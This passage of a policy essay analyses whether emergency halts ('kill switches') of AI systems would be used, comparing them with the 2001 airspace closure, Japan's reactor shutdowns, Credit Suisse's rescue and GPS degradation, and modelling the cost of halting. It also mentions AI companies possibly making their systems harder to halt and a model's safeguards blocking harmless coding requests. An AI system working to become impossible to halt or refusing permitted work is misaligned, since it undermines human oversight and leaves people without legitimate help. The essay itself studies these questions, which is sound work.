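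The closure also shows that an override can remain usable for decades without a full rehearsal. One likely reason is that people used its parts constantly. Controllers hold departures and divert planes during bad storms, and every pilot knows how to land, so Sliney was asking thousands of people to do something familiar at the same time.

### Japan's reactors after Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to a meltdown at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. At the time, 37 of Japan's 54 reactors were running. Nuclear power's share of the country's electricity fell from more than 30% to zero by May 2012.

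After the accident, most of Japan's reactors stopped for regular inspections rather than because a minister ordered them all off at once. Reactors there have to stop for inspection about every 13 months, and operators could not win political consent to start them again. The difficult decision therefore became whether to restart. In the simulation by Yan and colleagues, when handing over control was difficult, whoever was already in charge tended to stay in charge. Japan's inspection rules meant that this inertia kept the reactors off.

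Japan replaced its nuclear power with electricity from idle coal, gas and oil plants, and the share of electricity from fossil fuels rose from 62% to 88% in four years. *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) cites a government estimate that replacing nuclear power cost 3.1 trillion yen a year from 2011 to 2014, or 0.65% of Japan's GDP. That was roughly $34 billion at the exchange rates of the time.

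Customers paid much of this through their bills. Between January 2011 and December 2014, household electricity prices rose 38% in the Tokyo region, which had relied heavily on nuclear power, but only 14% in Okinawa, which had no reactors. Neidell and colleagues used these regional differences to estimate how many people died because of higher electricity prices.

Using monthly data from 21 large cities, they found that a 10% rise in price cut households' electricity use by about 3%, with larger cuts in winter than in summer. Most Japanese homes are heated by electricity. They also found that each extra hour below freezing raised a city's death rate by 0.028%. A 10% rise in price added about 0.01 percentage points to that effect, but made no clear difference in milder weather, when heating matters less.

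From this, Neidell and colleagues calculate that higher prices caused at least 1,280 deaths in those cities from 2011 to 2014. The cities hold 28% of Japan's population, so the national figure would be more than 4,500 if the rest of the country responded in the same way. That is a large assumption, because people in small towns differ in housing, income and age. The estimate also leaves out any deaths from the smoke of the extra coal, oil and gas that was burned.

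The Cato Institute (2020), an American think tank that favours free markets, published a research brief on the study. The brief concludes that ending nuclear production contributed to more deaths than the accident did. The evacuation caused an estimated 1,232 deaths, and one projection puts eventual radiation deaths at 130.

But this comparison doesn't settle whether the halt was a mistake, since the halt couldn't have saved people already harmed by the accident. Its benefit was a lower risk of another one. Counting only lives and not the fuel bill, four years without reactors had to prevent more than three further accidents as deadly as Fukushima to outweigh 4,500 deaths. If the chance of one more accident in those years was 10%, that accident would have had to kill more than 45,000 people for the halt to save lives overall. A meltdown near a big city might conceivably have done so. Shutting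 down a reactor also doesn't remove all the danger, because its fuel needs cooling for years. The Fukushima reactors that melted down had shut off automatically when the earthquake struck.

Japan probably halted its reactors for too long, at least if the aim was to save lives. This is the opposite of what we would expect from the argument about dependence, and it helps explain this that the harm from the halt was hard to see and came slowly. Earlier, the victims of a halt seemed easier to see than the people it saved. But in Japan the evacuees were on television, while the people who died because they had turned down the heating looked like any other winter deaths and couldn't be individually identified. Power companies also had to cut costs before regulators would approve higher prices, so bills rose gradually, long after the reactors had stopped.

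The one exception was at Oi, where two reactors ran again from July 2012 to September 2013 because the government feared summer power cuts in the Kansai region around Osaka. Kansai had drawn 44% of its electricity from nuclear power, as much as any region in Japan. Hokkaido in the north had been equally dependent, but its reactors stayed off.

### Credit Suisse in 2023

After the 2008 financial crisis, governments gave themselves a power called resolution for dealing with failing banks. Officials take control of the bank and impose its losses on shareholders and then on certain creditors, while its essential services continue. The main tool for large banks is the bail-in, which cancels the existing shares and turns bonds into new shares, making the bondholders the bank's owners. A bail-in overrides the owners without closing the bank, so it ought to be much easier to use than a complete halt.

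Credit Suisse had suffered years of scandals and losses. Customers withdrew more than 100 billion Swiss francs in the autumn of 2022, after rumours spread on social media, and the Swiss regulator, FINMA, began drafting a resolution order. It valued the bank twice, brought in American and British regulators, and cut the time it needed for a resolution to five days. By the evening of Saturday 18 March 2023, the bank was running out of cash and the order was ready to sign. The order would have converted more than 50 billion francs of bonds into shares. The bank would have reopened on Monday with core capital equal to about 44% of its risk-weighted assets, far more than a healthy bank normally holds, according to the Financial Stability Board's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023).

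FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, never signed the resolution order for Credit Suisse. On Sunday, 19 March 2023, UBS agreed to take over the bank, after the government suspended the right of both banks' shareholders to vote on the deal. The government promised to cover up to 9 billion francs of UBS's losses after UBS bore the first 5 billion. Including emergency loans, the state and the central bank made 257 billion francs available, of which the banks drew 168 billion, according to the Swiss Parliament's inquiry report, *Conduct of federal authorities in the context of the Credit Suisse crisis* (2024). UBS gave up the guarantees in August 2023, and they cost the federal budget nothing.

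The finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, said that a bank of this kind could legally be wound up. "In practice, however, the economic damage would be considerable," she added, as reported in BusinessLIVE's *Switzerland was right to back Credit Suisse rescue plan, report notes* (2023). Her remark describes nominal authority, but it doesn't explain why the authorities rejected the bail-in they had prepared, because winding up a bank means closing it, which the bail-in was designed to avoid.

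Their stated reasons had more to do with contagion. Three American banks were in trouble or had just failed, and the Swiss feared that imposing losses on Credit Suisse's bondholders would make investors abandon other banks. They also doubted that customers would return to a bank that had new capital but the same damaged reputation. American law added a legal difficulty, because it would have treated converting the bonds into shares as a sale of securities. Such a sale must be registered or exempted, and the American regulator does not grant these exemptions in advance.

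Nobody can tell whether the fear of contagion was justified. Thirteen large investors told the Financial Stability Board that markets had expected a resolution and saw the bank's troubles as specific to it. Most of the people a separate Swiss expert group interviewed also rated the danger of a global crisis much lower than the Swiss authorities did. But investors risk nothing by saying afterwards that they would have stayed calm. According to the Swiss inquiry, the Swiss authorities had the impression that their foreign counterparts expected a financial meltdown if Credit Suisse was liquidated, and were therefore keen on a quick merger.

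That spring, American regulators did take over Signature Bank, First Republic and Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets. They had far less detailed plans for these banks than FINMA had for Credit Suisse, so good preparation doesn't explain who used the power. The American banks were smaller and less international. For Silicon Valley Bank and Signature, regulators also invoked an exception that protected deposits above the normal insurance limit. By removing the losses most likely to cause panic elsewhere, they in effect reduced the harm from a halt before imposing it.

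FINMA told the Financial Stability Board that the Swiss would have used their plan if the merger talks had failed. After 79 hearings, the inquiry could not establish what would have happened. The government was also considering temporary state ownership and a forced sale to UBS, and apparently had not agreed on a second choice. FINMA's claim is plausible because it had a finished order and no time left, but it made the claim after the event, when saying otherwise would have been embarrassing.

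The unused plan may still have influenced the outcome. On Sunday morning Credit Suisse was refusing UBS's terms, and officials warned its chairman that without a deal they would have to liquidate the bank. They also raised the prospect of a higher price. The bank accepted that afternoon.

Credit Suisse is therefore weaker evidence of an unusable override than it first appears. The authorities had an alternative they preferred, and FINMA regards resolution as a last resort for when nothing else would stabilise a bank equally well. The next case will be harder, because Switzerland now has one global bank instead of two, and no larger Swiss bank exists to buy it. The merger let officials avoid using the override once, but it also made them more dependent on the bank they may next need to use it on.

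### The accuracy of GPS

The American military built and runs the Global Positioning System (GPS), a network of satellites. From March 1990 it deliberately made the civilian signal slightly false, causing errors of around 100 metres, to stop enemies from using GPS to guide weapons. American forces had special receivers that could remove the error. This feature, called Selective Availability, was a partial halt because it made the service worse for everyone outside the American military and its partners without stopping it.

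The US military had been deliberately degrading the civilian GPS signal for less than six months when it stopped in September 1990, as American troops gathered for the Gulf War. It did not resume until July 1991, according to the official *GPS & Selective Availability Q&A* (2000). The armed forces did not have enough military receivers. Many soldiers were using commercial ones that they had brought or their families had sent, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GPS in Peace and War* (1996). The degradation was designed to deny accurate positions to an enemy in wartime, but the military could not use it in its first war because its own troops depended on the civilian signal.

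The government's power to degrade the civilian GPS signal also became less effective. A ground station at a known location can measure the deliberate error and broadcast a correction to nearby receivers. By 1995 commercial services did this across most of the populated world, with accuracy approaching one metre, according to the National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995). The FAA, the Coast Guard and the Army Corps of Engineers were also building or planning systems to correct the error that the military was adding. The council thought that any enemy sophisticated enough to build GPS-guided weapons could obtain corrections, and it recommended jamming the signal in war zones instead.

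In April 2000 Defense Secretary William Cohen advised President Bill Clinton to end the degradation of civilian GPS. Clinton's advisers passed on his view in a memo that the Clinton Presidential Library (2026) has since declassified. Cohen saw only "minimal military utility" in the feature and thought the economic and diplomatic benefits of better civilian GPS far outweighed it. The military could block signals region by region if a threat arose. The advisers gave another reason, which was to discourage Europe from building its own system, Galileo. Clinton agreed, and the degradation ended at the start of May. He publicly called GPS "a global utility" (Clinton, 2000, *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*).

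The government kept the ability to degrade civilian GPS signals again. On 17 September 2001, six days after grounding every civilian aircraft, it announced that it had not resumed the degradation and that its policy had not changed. In September 2007 it decided to buy new satellites without the feature, which would make the end of the degradation permanent and remove a worry for civilian users, according to the government web page *Selective Availability*. An official advisory board had argued that merely keeping the feature bred mistrust abroad while rivals to GPS were emerging, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The White House statement, which Slater (2007) circulated, described the decision as a sign that users could count on GPS, but Europe still built its own system, Galileo.

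Dependence only partly explains why the United States gave up the power to degrade civilian GPS. Civilian GPS was worth more than $8 billion a year by 2000, so degrading it would have done more economic harm than before, which raised C in the decision rule. But correction services had made degradation less likely to stop an attack, which lowered e, and regional jamming could do the same job with less disruption. Those last two changes would have given the United States good reason to give up the power even if civilian use had never grown.

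The US government did less to prepare for losing GPS altogether. The obvious fallback was Loran-C, a network of ground-based radio transmitters that ships and aircraft had used for decades. In 2000 the government said it would keep evaluating whether it needed Loran-C as a backup. In 2008 the Department of Homeland Security announced that an improved version would be the national backup, but in February 2010 the Coast Guard switched off the American transmitters to save about $35 million a year. In December 2018 Congress told the Department of Transportation to set up a ground-based backup for GPS timing within two years, if Congress funded it. The deadline passed without a working system. Loran-C is a clear example of how fallbacks decay. Users had moved to something better, and the old system looked like waste even though closing it saved very little.

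### What separates the used powers from the unused ones?

| System | Did the authority use its power? | Visible disaster? | Spare capacity? | Known end date? | Fear of contagion? | Was the system itself the danger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American airspace, 2001 | Yes | Yes | Very little | No | No | Yes |
| Japan's reactors, from 2011 | Yes, gradually | Yes | Yes, idle power plants | No | No | Yes |
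| Credit Suisse, 2023 | No | A bank run, but no wider crisis yet | Yes, UBS | No, the losses would be permanent | Yes | Only if it collapsed |
| GPS degradation, 2000 | Gave it up | No | Yes, correction services | No | No | No, the danger was an enemy's use of it |

The cases differ most clearly in the last column. Aircraft had become weapons and a reactor had melted down, so grounding aircraft and shutting down reactors addressed the danger directly. Credit Suisse was dangerous mainly because it might stop working. GPS was harmless in itself, and degrading it to hinder a few enemies also hurt millions of ordinary users.

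Both halts also followed a visible disaster, which probably made the public willing to bear them. But a disaster isn't enough by itself. In September 2001, the government decided not to start degrading GPS accuracy again. Better accuracy had played no part in how the hijackers took control of the planes, so degrading it would have harmed users with no obvious benefit.

None of the authorities had an end date to announce, so end dates made no difference, but both halts had some limit on the accumulating harm. In the earlier formula, that harm depends on how much of the service the fallbacks fail to replace and how long the halt lasts. Nothing could replace a flight across the Atlantic in September 2001, but most airports reopened within days. Japan's reactors stayed off for years, while old power plants replaced nearly all the electricity. Neither halt was both long and without a fallback,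 a combination that heavy dependence on AI might eventually produce.

Spare capacity made the halt tolerable in Japan, but it made the override unnecessary in Switzerland, where there was a healthy rival. A good fallback therefore doesn't always lead to more halts, since it may also give authorities a less drastic option.

Contagion is the most troublesome of these factors, because the halting cost then depends on what people believe. If investors panic when officials seize a bank, the seizure may cause the crisis it was meant to prevent, and C approaches or exceeds eH. Even discussing the power can be dangerous. In November 2022 the Swiss decided against introducing a public guarantee for emergency loans to Credit Suisse, partly because the bank feared the market's reaction. Three times that autumn, the bank had also chosen not to draw on central bank loans, partly because it would have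 had to disclose them. The holder of such a power has to guess at other people's fears, and if the guess is too pessimistic, a usable power will go unused and nobody will learn that it was usable.

Whom a halt harms also seems to matter. The FAA lost no fares when it closed the airspace, and Japanese power companies passed much of their fuel bill to customers. The American military, by contrast, would have handicapped its own soldiers if it had kept degrading GPS in 1990. The Pentagon's slow removal of Claude is similar, because the Pentagon also depended on the system it was removing.

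### Which cases are missing?

Four cases can disprove the claim that authorities never use disruptive overrides, but they are very weak evidence of how often authorities use them. As with the AI withdrawals, decisions not to halt a system seldom leave a public record.

Even the cases that were investigated have gaps in their records. Swiss ministers discussed Credit Suisse in late 2022 without written documents, because the finance minister feared leaks. He and the head of the central bank met Credit Suisse's chairman in "non-meetings", and the inquiry never learned what they discussed at most of them. In the final weekend, the main crisis committee kept no minutes. The American memo about GPS was secret for years, and the Clinton Presidential Library still withholds most of Cohen's two-page recommendation. If so much is missing from the records of decisions that ended in a public announcement,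 halts that officials considered and quietly rejected have probably left almost no record.

An opposite bias makes halting look more exceptional than it is, because short halts that cause little trouble, such as pauses in stock-market trading, are too ordinary to become famous cases. Some very expensive halts also went ahead. In the spring of 2020 governments closed much of their economies to slow the spread of COVID-19, which cost far more than any halt described above, although they exempted hospitals, food shops and power stations. Governments have also shut down the internet and rationed electricity, but in those cases they often choose whom to cut off.

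A fairer test would start with a list of override powers rather than a list of halts. For each power, researchers would count how often its legal conditions were met and how often the holder then used it. Bank resolution may be the best place to start, since regulators must record when a bank fails. For the spring of 2023, researchers would have counted three uses in the United States and one refusal in Switzerland. The refusal involved the bank that, of the four, the most people abroad depended on.

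### How far do these cases carry over to AI?

Many AI systems have no equivalent to landing, the safe way to stop an aircraft that pilots already know. A company can stop a model in seconds, but a hospital or warehouse that uses it may need hours to pause its work safely, just as the 4,500 aircraft grounded on September 11, 2001 needed hours to land. Controllers that day could also speak to nearly every pilot directly, and everyone could see the attacks on television. The holder of an override over AI is more likely to be looking at ambiguous logs while the public sees nothing wrong. That is closer to the position of Swiss officials in the autumn of 2022, who had months of warning about Credit Suisse while the bank kept asking them to wait.

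Japan's reactors, unlike AI models, were easy to count and impossible to copy. Coal plants could supply the same electricity, so customers noticed only the change in price. AI models are poorer substitutes for each other, as the protests over GPT-4o showed. Power companies also had old plants standing idle, whereas few employers keep spare staff in case their AI system stops. Turning off the reactors gave no rival country a dangerous lead, but a government may fear that halting its best AI models would.

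The Swiss solution would fail against a dangerous model for a different reason. UBS took over Credit Suisse and kept its accounts and payments running, which was enough because the problems were bad management and lost confidence. A takeover might also rescue an AI company that had run out of money, but if the model itself is behaving dangerously, keeping it running under new owners would not remove the danger. Users' fear also does less damage to a model than to a bank, because a bank can fail when its customers expect it to, while a model keeps working even if half its users leave.

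Degrading the GPS signal is the closest parallel to restricting AI to prevent misuse, since both worsen a service for everybody to hinder a few dangerous users. The improved safeguards on Fable 5 did this on a small scale when they blocked harmless coding requests along with Amazon's technique. But a single government owned every GPS satellite and could change the signal worldwide with one command, while AI models belong to many companies in several countries, and some are free to download. Correction services took years to overcome the GPS degradation, but a user who loses one AI model can often switch to another the same day.

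## Does an override protect anyone if nobody expects it to be used?

An override can protect people even if its holder never uses it, as long as operators are more careful because they fear a halt. That protection disappears once operators expect the holder not to use the override. It can then even do harm, if its existence leads regulators and the public to accept a system they would otherwise have refused.

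### Why is the threat of a halt hard to keep?

In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the economists Kydland and Prescott describe a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. The government could announce that it will never build dams there, and people who believed this would live elsewhere. But people know that once houses exist, the government's best choice will be to protect them. So they build the houses, and the government builds the dams.

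AI operators can reason in the same way. Before anyone depends on a system, the government does best to announce that it will halt any dangerous system whatever the disruption, because this gives operators a reason to maintain fallbacks. If they don't maintain them, a halt becomes so disruptive that leaving the system running may be the better choice. Operators can foresee this, so they have little reason to believe the announcement.

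Kydland and Prescott make the point with a model of two periods. Let S be social welfare, π₂ the government's policy in the second period, and x₁ and x₂ what people do in each period. A government that can bind itself in advance takes account of how π₂ affects x₁. A government that waits until the second period treats x₁ as settled, so it ignores this term:

(∂x₁/∂π₂) × (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ × ∂x₂/∂x₁)

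The first bracket measures how much people's early behaviour depends on the policy they expect later. The second measures how much that behaviour affects welfare, directly and through what people do afterwards. The two governments choose the same policy only if one of the brackets is zero. For AI, this would mean either that operators prepare equally well whether or not they expect a halt, or that their preparations make no difference to anyone.

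The government in this model is not ignorant, selfish or short-sighted. The problem is therefore separate from an official's fear of blame, and appointing a braver official would not solve it.

Kydland and Prescott concluded that governments should follow rules instead of making the best decision case by case. If officials can go back on a promise not to rescue anyone, the public may treat the promise as "cheap talk", as the St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* puts it. The American kill switch bill leaves the decision to the Secretary. A rule that required a halt would be more believable, but it would force the Secretary to act on false alarms. A simpler solution for the flood plain is to prohibit building there. The equivalent for AI would be to require fallbacks by law.

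### Would an operator pay for a fallback?

The same invented catastrophe as before would do $2,000 billion of harm, and a halt has a 60% chance of averting it. The operator can maintain a fallback for ten years for a total of $2 billion. With the fallback, a halt would cost society $10 billion instead of $300 billion, and it would cost the operator itself $5 billion instead of $50 billion.

The detector described earlier checks the system once a year, with the same chance of an alarm each time, so the chance of one over the decade is about 10%. After an alarm, the probability of catastrophe is 8.7%, and the holder must decide at once whether to use the override.

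Society would gain from the fallback. Without it, the halting threshold is 25%, and the holder would leave the system running after an alarm. With it, the threshold is 0.83%, so the holder would halt the system, for an expected net benefit of about $94 billion. A 10% chance of that benefit is worth $9.4 billion, more than the $2 billion the fallback costs.

The operator's interests are different. With the fallback, it pays $2 billion and has a 10% chance of losing another $5 billion, an expected cost of $2.5 billion. Without the fallback, it expects to lose nothing, because the holder won't order a halt. The operator would refuse even a free fallback, because having one makes a halt more likely.

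A believable threat to halt the system after any alarm would persuade the operator to pay for a fallback after all, because going without one would then have a higher expected cost, $5 billion. But if the operator ignored the threat, carrying it out would cost society $300 billion for an expected benefit of $104 billion.

A bailout weakens the threat further. Let q be the operator's estimate of the chance that an alarm leads to a halt if it has no fallback. Let b be the share of the resulting loss that it expects the government to cover, and assume that the government would not cover the smaller loss of an operator with a fallback. The operator pays for the fallback only if

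0.1 × q × (1 − b) × $50bn > $2.5bn

which means that q × (1 − b) must exceed one half.

| Chance of a halt without a fallback | Share of loss the government covers | Expected loss without a fallback | Does the operator pay for one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | $5bn | Yes |
| 100% | 60% | $2bn | No |
| 80% | 40% | $2.4bn | No |
| 20% | None | $1bn | No |
| 0% | None | Nothing | No |

In the third row, the operator thinks a halt is likely and that it would bear most of the loss, but it still declines.

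### What do banks gain from being too big to fail?

Banks offer the best evidence about such expectations, because market prices reflect them. Investors who expect a government to rescue a bank will accept a lower return, so the bank gets cheaper funding than its rivals.

*Did Too-Big-To-Fail Reforms Work Globally?* (2020), a Liberty Street Economics post by a New York Fed economist, compares the cost of equity for the most important banks with that for other large banks. The most important banks' advantage was 1.57% a year before the 2008 financial crisis, averaged 2.37% between the crisis and the start of reforms in 2011, and averaged 1.37% after that. The advantage fell by one percentage point after the reforms began, but only to slightly below its level before the crisis. Other changes in those years may explain some of the fall, and a separate comparison showed a reduction in Europe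 and the United States but not in Asia.

Berndt, Duffie and Zhu (2025), in *The Decline of Too Big to Fail*, found a clearer change among America's largest banks. After adjusting for insolvency risk, they estimate that these banks' wholesale borrowing costs rose by roughly 170% after the crisis. According to the American Economic Association's summary, *Still too big to fail?* (2025), their model implies that before the crisis investors saw only about a 5% chance that the government would let a huge insolvent bank go without a bailout. That chance rose to around 10% afterwards and eventually to as much as 20%. The evidence from debt probably deserves more weight than that from shares, since bailouts often protect a bank's lenders while its shareholders lose heavily.

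The Financial Stability Board (2021) concluded that the reforms had reduced moral hazard, which means taking more risk because others are expected to bear the cost. But few banks had gone through resolution, so the Board had to rely on indirect evidence. The economist Hellwig (2021) criticised an earlier draft of the Board's assessment in *Twelve Years after the Financial Crisis* and argued that too-big-to-fail "is still with us".

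More than a decade of reform thus raised the perceived chance of no bailout to 20% at most. An AI operator that thought a halt was equally unlikely would be in the fourth row of the table and would not pay for a fallback.

Firms may also pay to become indispensable. *How Much Did Banks Pay to Become Too-Big-To-Fail*, a Philadelphia Fed study of American bank mergers from 1991 to 2004, estimates that banks paid at least $15 billion extra for eight mergers that took them past $100 billion in assets. That size was widely thought to guarantee a rescue, though some of the premium may have bought ordinary advantages of being large. An AI company could seek similar protection for less, for example by offering hospitals a discount to build its model into their records systems.

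The evidence is less clear on whether protected firms then take more risk. Germany's savings banks lost their government guarantees in 2001, and *The impact of public guarantees on bank risk taking* found that they responded by cutting off their riskiest borrowers. Average loan size fell by 17.2%. But *Government Guarantees and Bank Risk Taking Incentives* (2014) found that the Landesbanken, Germany's large regional public banks, lent to riskier borrowers after the government announced that they would lose their guarantees too.

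In theory, a guarantee can either raise or lower a bank's risk-taking, as VoxEU explains. It encourages risk by shifting losses to others, but it also makes the bank more valuable, so its owners have more to lose. The Landesbanken that expected to lose the most value from losing their guarantees increased their risk the most. An AI company that expects never to face a halt might likewise become more careful to protect its future profits. I doubt this would be enough to prevent a catastrophe, because the owners can lose no more than the company is worth, however much harm it does to everyone else.

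The Landesbanken case also suggests a risk in giving long advance notice, because the banks could keep issuing guaranteed bonds until 2005. If a government announced that it would enforce an override in four years, AI companies might spend those years making their systems harder to halt.

### Are AI companies becoming too big to halt?

In November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested a federal "backstop" for investment in AI infrastructure. She retreated after a public outcry, according to the Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*. David Sacks, the White House adviser, promptly wrote that there would be "no federal bailout for AI", as Marketing AI Institute's *Is OpenAI Already Too Big to Fail?* reports. Weeks later, he wrote that AI-related investment accounted for half of GDP growth, that a reversal would risk a recession, and that "we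 can't afford to go backwards". Sacks was not offering a bailout, but a government could probably use much the same argument to justify one.

In *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, the policy analyst Anton Leicht argues that OpenAI benefits if ending government support for AI looks too damaging, because President Trump has often been quick to drop partners who became a burden. His argument concerns subsidies and favourable policy, but if abandoning a company would be damaging, halting it may be too.

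Promises not to rescue AI companies have become more explicit. In November 2026, the Revolving Door Project urged Democrats to rule out public money for the industry under any circumstances (*RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout*, 2026). Three days later, the California senator Adam Schiff told investors not to expect a repeat of the 2008 bailouts (*No AI company is too big to fail*, 2026). He wrote that AI makes up an estimated 3.6% of the American economy and would attract nearly $1 trillion of investment that year.

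Schiff's own account of 2008 shows why investors may not believe him. Officials said the trouble in subprime mortgages was contained, then begged for a bailout, and Congress "reluctantly" approved one in the middle of the crisis. Schiff can't bind a future Congress any more than the politicians of the early 2000s could.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout (2025) sets out two conditions for AI companies to count on government help after a disaster. The disaster must be big enough to provoke an emergency response, and the government must consider the industry too important to lose. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, thinks the first condition holds and the second looks increasingly likely to. Even without a bailout, favourable loans, government contracts, emergency services and relief for victims would all spare a company some of the cost of its mistakes.

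Trout also gives reasons to doubt that a rescue would come. Government help for the companies responsible for the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill appears to have been quite limited, though they did rely on the government's emergency response. A major AI accident might also lead to harsh regulation instead of a rescue. Such a backlash would make a halt more likely, but only after the harm an override is supposed to prevent had happened.

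*AI Isn't Too Big To Fail*, an article in the sceptical newsletter Where's Your Ed At, argues that there is too little demand for AI to justify the industry's spending. If so, halting an AI system should cause little disruption, and the override should remain usable. But a company that borrows heavily to build data centres could endanger its lenders before many people depend on its model.

Being too big to fail is also different from being too big to halt. A government could let an AI company's investors lose everything while its models kept running under a new owner, or it could compensate the investors and switch the models off. Schiff's promise concerns the investors, so even if it were credible, it would not show that anyone would order a halt. Similarly, Sacks defended the June 2026 order against two of Anthropic's models despite his worry about a general reversal in AI investment.

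Debt connects the two problems. If a halt would bankrupt a heavily indebted company and its lenders, that damage is part of the halting cost. A recession that cut a year's US output by 1% would do roughly $300 billion of harm, enough by itself to raise the threshold in the example to 25%. Schiff wants companies and lenders to reduce their debts before a crisis, which would make a halt less damaging whether or not anyone believes his promise.

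### Could an unused switch make people less safe?

Regulators may approve a risky system because they think they can stop it later. Suppose a system would bring $30 billion of benefits but has a 2% chance of causing the $2,000 billion catastrophe. The expected harm is $40 billion, so a regulator with no override should refuse it. With an override that would avert 60% of such catastrophes, the expected harm falls to $16 billion, so the regulator approves the system.

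If the holder would never order a halt, the expected harm is still $40 billion. Approval then leaves society $10 billion worse off on average than if the override had never existed. Ignoring the cost of a halt, approval is justified only if the holder would use the override in at least 42% of the cases that call for it. A usable override rightly lets people benefit from systems that would otherwise be too dangerous.

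Nobody seems to have measured how much false assurance AI overrides create, but the conditions for it exist. Hall reports that Anthropic's chief executive called for slower AI progress in September 2026, and that within days his co-founder Jack Clark floated mandatory kill switches. The two ideas are compatible, but a legislator who didn't want to slow the industry could easily support kill switches as a substitute, and they would be a poor substitute if nobody would use them.

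### What happens to a procedure that nobody uses?

People forget how to carry out an unused procedure, and the information it relies on goes out of date. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, told Hall that companies without the right policies "have no prayer in a kill switch system". Even good policies need updating, because staff leave, suppliers change and engineers connect the model to new systems.

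Suppose a halt requires five steps: finding the system, identifying who can stop it, reaching them, giving an order they accept, and checking that it worked. If each step has a 95% chance of success, all five succeed 77% of the time. If neglect cuts each chance to 80%, all five succeed only 33% of the time. That would reduce a halt's chance of averting a catastrophe from 60% to about 25%. If a halt costs $80 billion, the threshold for halting would rise from 6.7% to 15.7%, so a single alarm would no longer justify a halt, even though dependence had not increased.

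The holder may not notice the decline, because a procedure that is never used has no chance to fail. Drills can reveal some of the problems. Preparation can also be incomplete from the start. Liberty Street Economics noted in 2020 that few authorities had signed the cross-border agreements needed to resolve particular banks, although major banks had on average more than 1,000 subsidiaries in over 40 jurisdictions. In 2023, American securities law was one of the obstacles to using the Swiss plan for resolving Credit Suisse.

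### What is an unused power still good for?

A small chance of a halt can still deter carelessness if precautions are cheap. Suppose that one alarm in five comes with evidence strong enough to justify halting the system even without a fallback. The operator then expects to lose $1 billion from halts if it has no fallback and $0.5 billion if it has one, so it will pay up to $0.5 billion for a fallback, but not the $2 billion in the example. If a system has become too costly to halt on any evidence, the override gives its operator no reason to take precautions.

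Deterrence works better when the authorities lose little by imposing the penalty. International bank regulators, for example, keep the top category for systemically important banks empty to deter banks from growing into it. A bank that did would have to hold more capital. Banks can believe this threat because carrying it out would not shut anything down.

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes something similar for systems that AI developers use internally. Safety requirements would increase with a system's computing power, its autonomy and the number of other systems and users it could affect. This would make it less profitable to become indispensable. But the scheme would start as voluntary, and a rule that politicians can easily repeal solves only part of the commitment problem. Mehta notes that American rules for designating important financial institutions were tightened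 and then partly loosened as politics changed.

An unused power can also help its holder bargain. If an operator sees a 20% chance of a halt that would cost it $50 billion, it should accept any safety measure that costs less than $10 billion to avoid the halt. The holder could therefore obtain a remedy even when a halt wouldn't be worthwhile. Swiss officials used the prospect of liquidation to press Credit Suisse into a merger, although they badly wanted to avoid a liquidation. Anthropic accepted new obligations to get Fable 5 back, but that halt had already happened and had caused little disruption. An operator that knows the evidence is weak and a halt would be ruinous can refuse, expecting the holder not to act, so the holder's bargaining power depends partly on the operator's uncertainty.

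The same authority may permit smaller interventions. Suppose disabling one dangerous capability costs $10 billion and has a 20% chance of averting the catastrophe. Its threshold is 2.5%, so one alarm is enough to justify it, whereas a full halt at $300 billion has a threshold of 25%. When both options are available, the full halt is the better choice only if the probability of catastrophe is above about 36%. Under this rule, a holder who has the smaller option will therefore be right to wait longer before ordering a full halt.

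An override that is useless against moderate dangers may still work against extreme ones. If the catastrophe were ten times as large, one alarm would justify a $300 billion halt, even if neglect had cut the halt's chance of success to 25%. This is the strongest reason to keep an override that nobody expects to be used, but the override helps only if its holder can recognise an extreme danger in time to stop it.

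## Are costly overrides used partially and selectively instead?

A holder who will not halt a whole system can often halt part of it. This becomes more tempting as dependence grows, because a full halt harms some users far more than others. A few hospitals, banks and power companies may suffer most of the harm, so sparing them makes the order much less damaging. The holder can also spare its allies and anyone influential enough to cause trouble. Governments have often done both when shutting down the internet, leaving a long record.

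### When is a partial halt selective?

A partial halt covers only some functions, users, places or capabilities. It becomes selective when the holder of the override power chooses targets or exemptions based on convenience, influence or advantage rather than on where the danger is.

The decision rule shows where the line falls. Suppose that exempting a group of users avoids harm c but lowers the chance of averting the catastrophe by d. The exemption is worthwhile if

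c > p × d × H

In the earlier example, p is 8.7% after one alarm and H is $2,000 billion. Exempting hospitals avoids $50 billion of harm and lowers the chance of success by one percentage point, which is worth only about $1.7 billion, so the holder should spare them. Exempting a large defence contractor avoids $5 billion of harm but lowers the chance by ten points, which are worth about $17 billion, so the holder should cut the contractor off. But if the contractor's complaints lead the holder to count the contractor's losses four times over, the $5 billion is treated as $20 billion and the contractor keeps its access. This exemption is selective use even if the holder sincerely thinks the contractor is essential.

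Outsiders can seldom estimate d during an emergency, so they need cruder tests:

- Who keeps the service? An exemption for hospitals follows the harm that a halt would do. An exemption for officials' own phones does not.
- Who decides, and by what criteria? A list is more open to favours if one minister can change it in private than if someone with nothing to gain wrote the criteria before the emergency.
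- Does the dangerous function stop? If it carries on among the exempt users, or if the halt mostly affects people who had no part in it, the holder may have had another aim.

A halt can fail the last test through bad engineering alone, so a single failure proves little.

### How often do governments shut down the internet?

*Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026), a report for the digital rights group Access Now and its partners, counts at least 313 internet shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 the year before. Armed conflict was behind 125 of them and protests behind 64. Internet Society's *Tracking Internet Shutdown, 2019—2025* recorded 916 shutdowns over seven years, and 70.8% of them lasted a day or less.

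The usual cost estimate comes from Top10VPN's *The Cost of Internet Shutdowns in 2025*, which puts the harm at $19.7 billion for the year, including $11.9 billion in Russia. Top10VPN reviews virtual private networks (VPNs), which people use to get around blocks, so it has some incentive to report a high figure. It also stops counting a blocked social network after a year because it assumes users have moved elsewhere by then.

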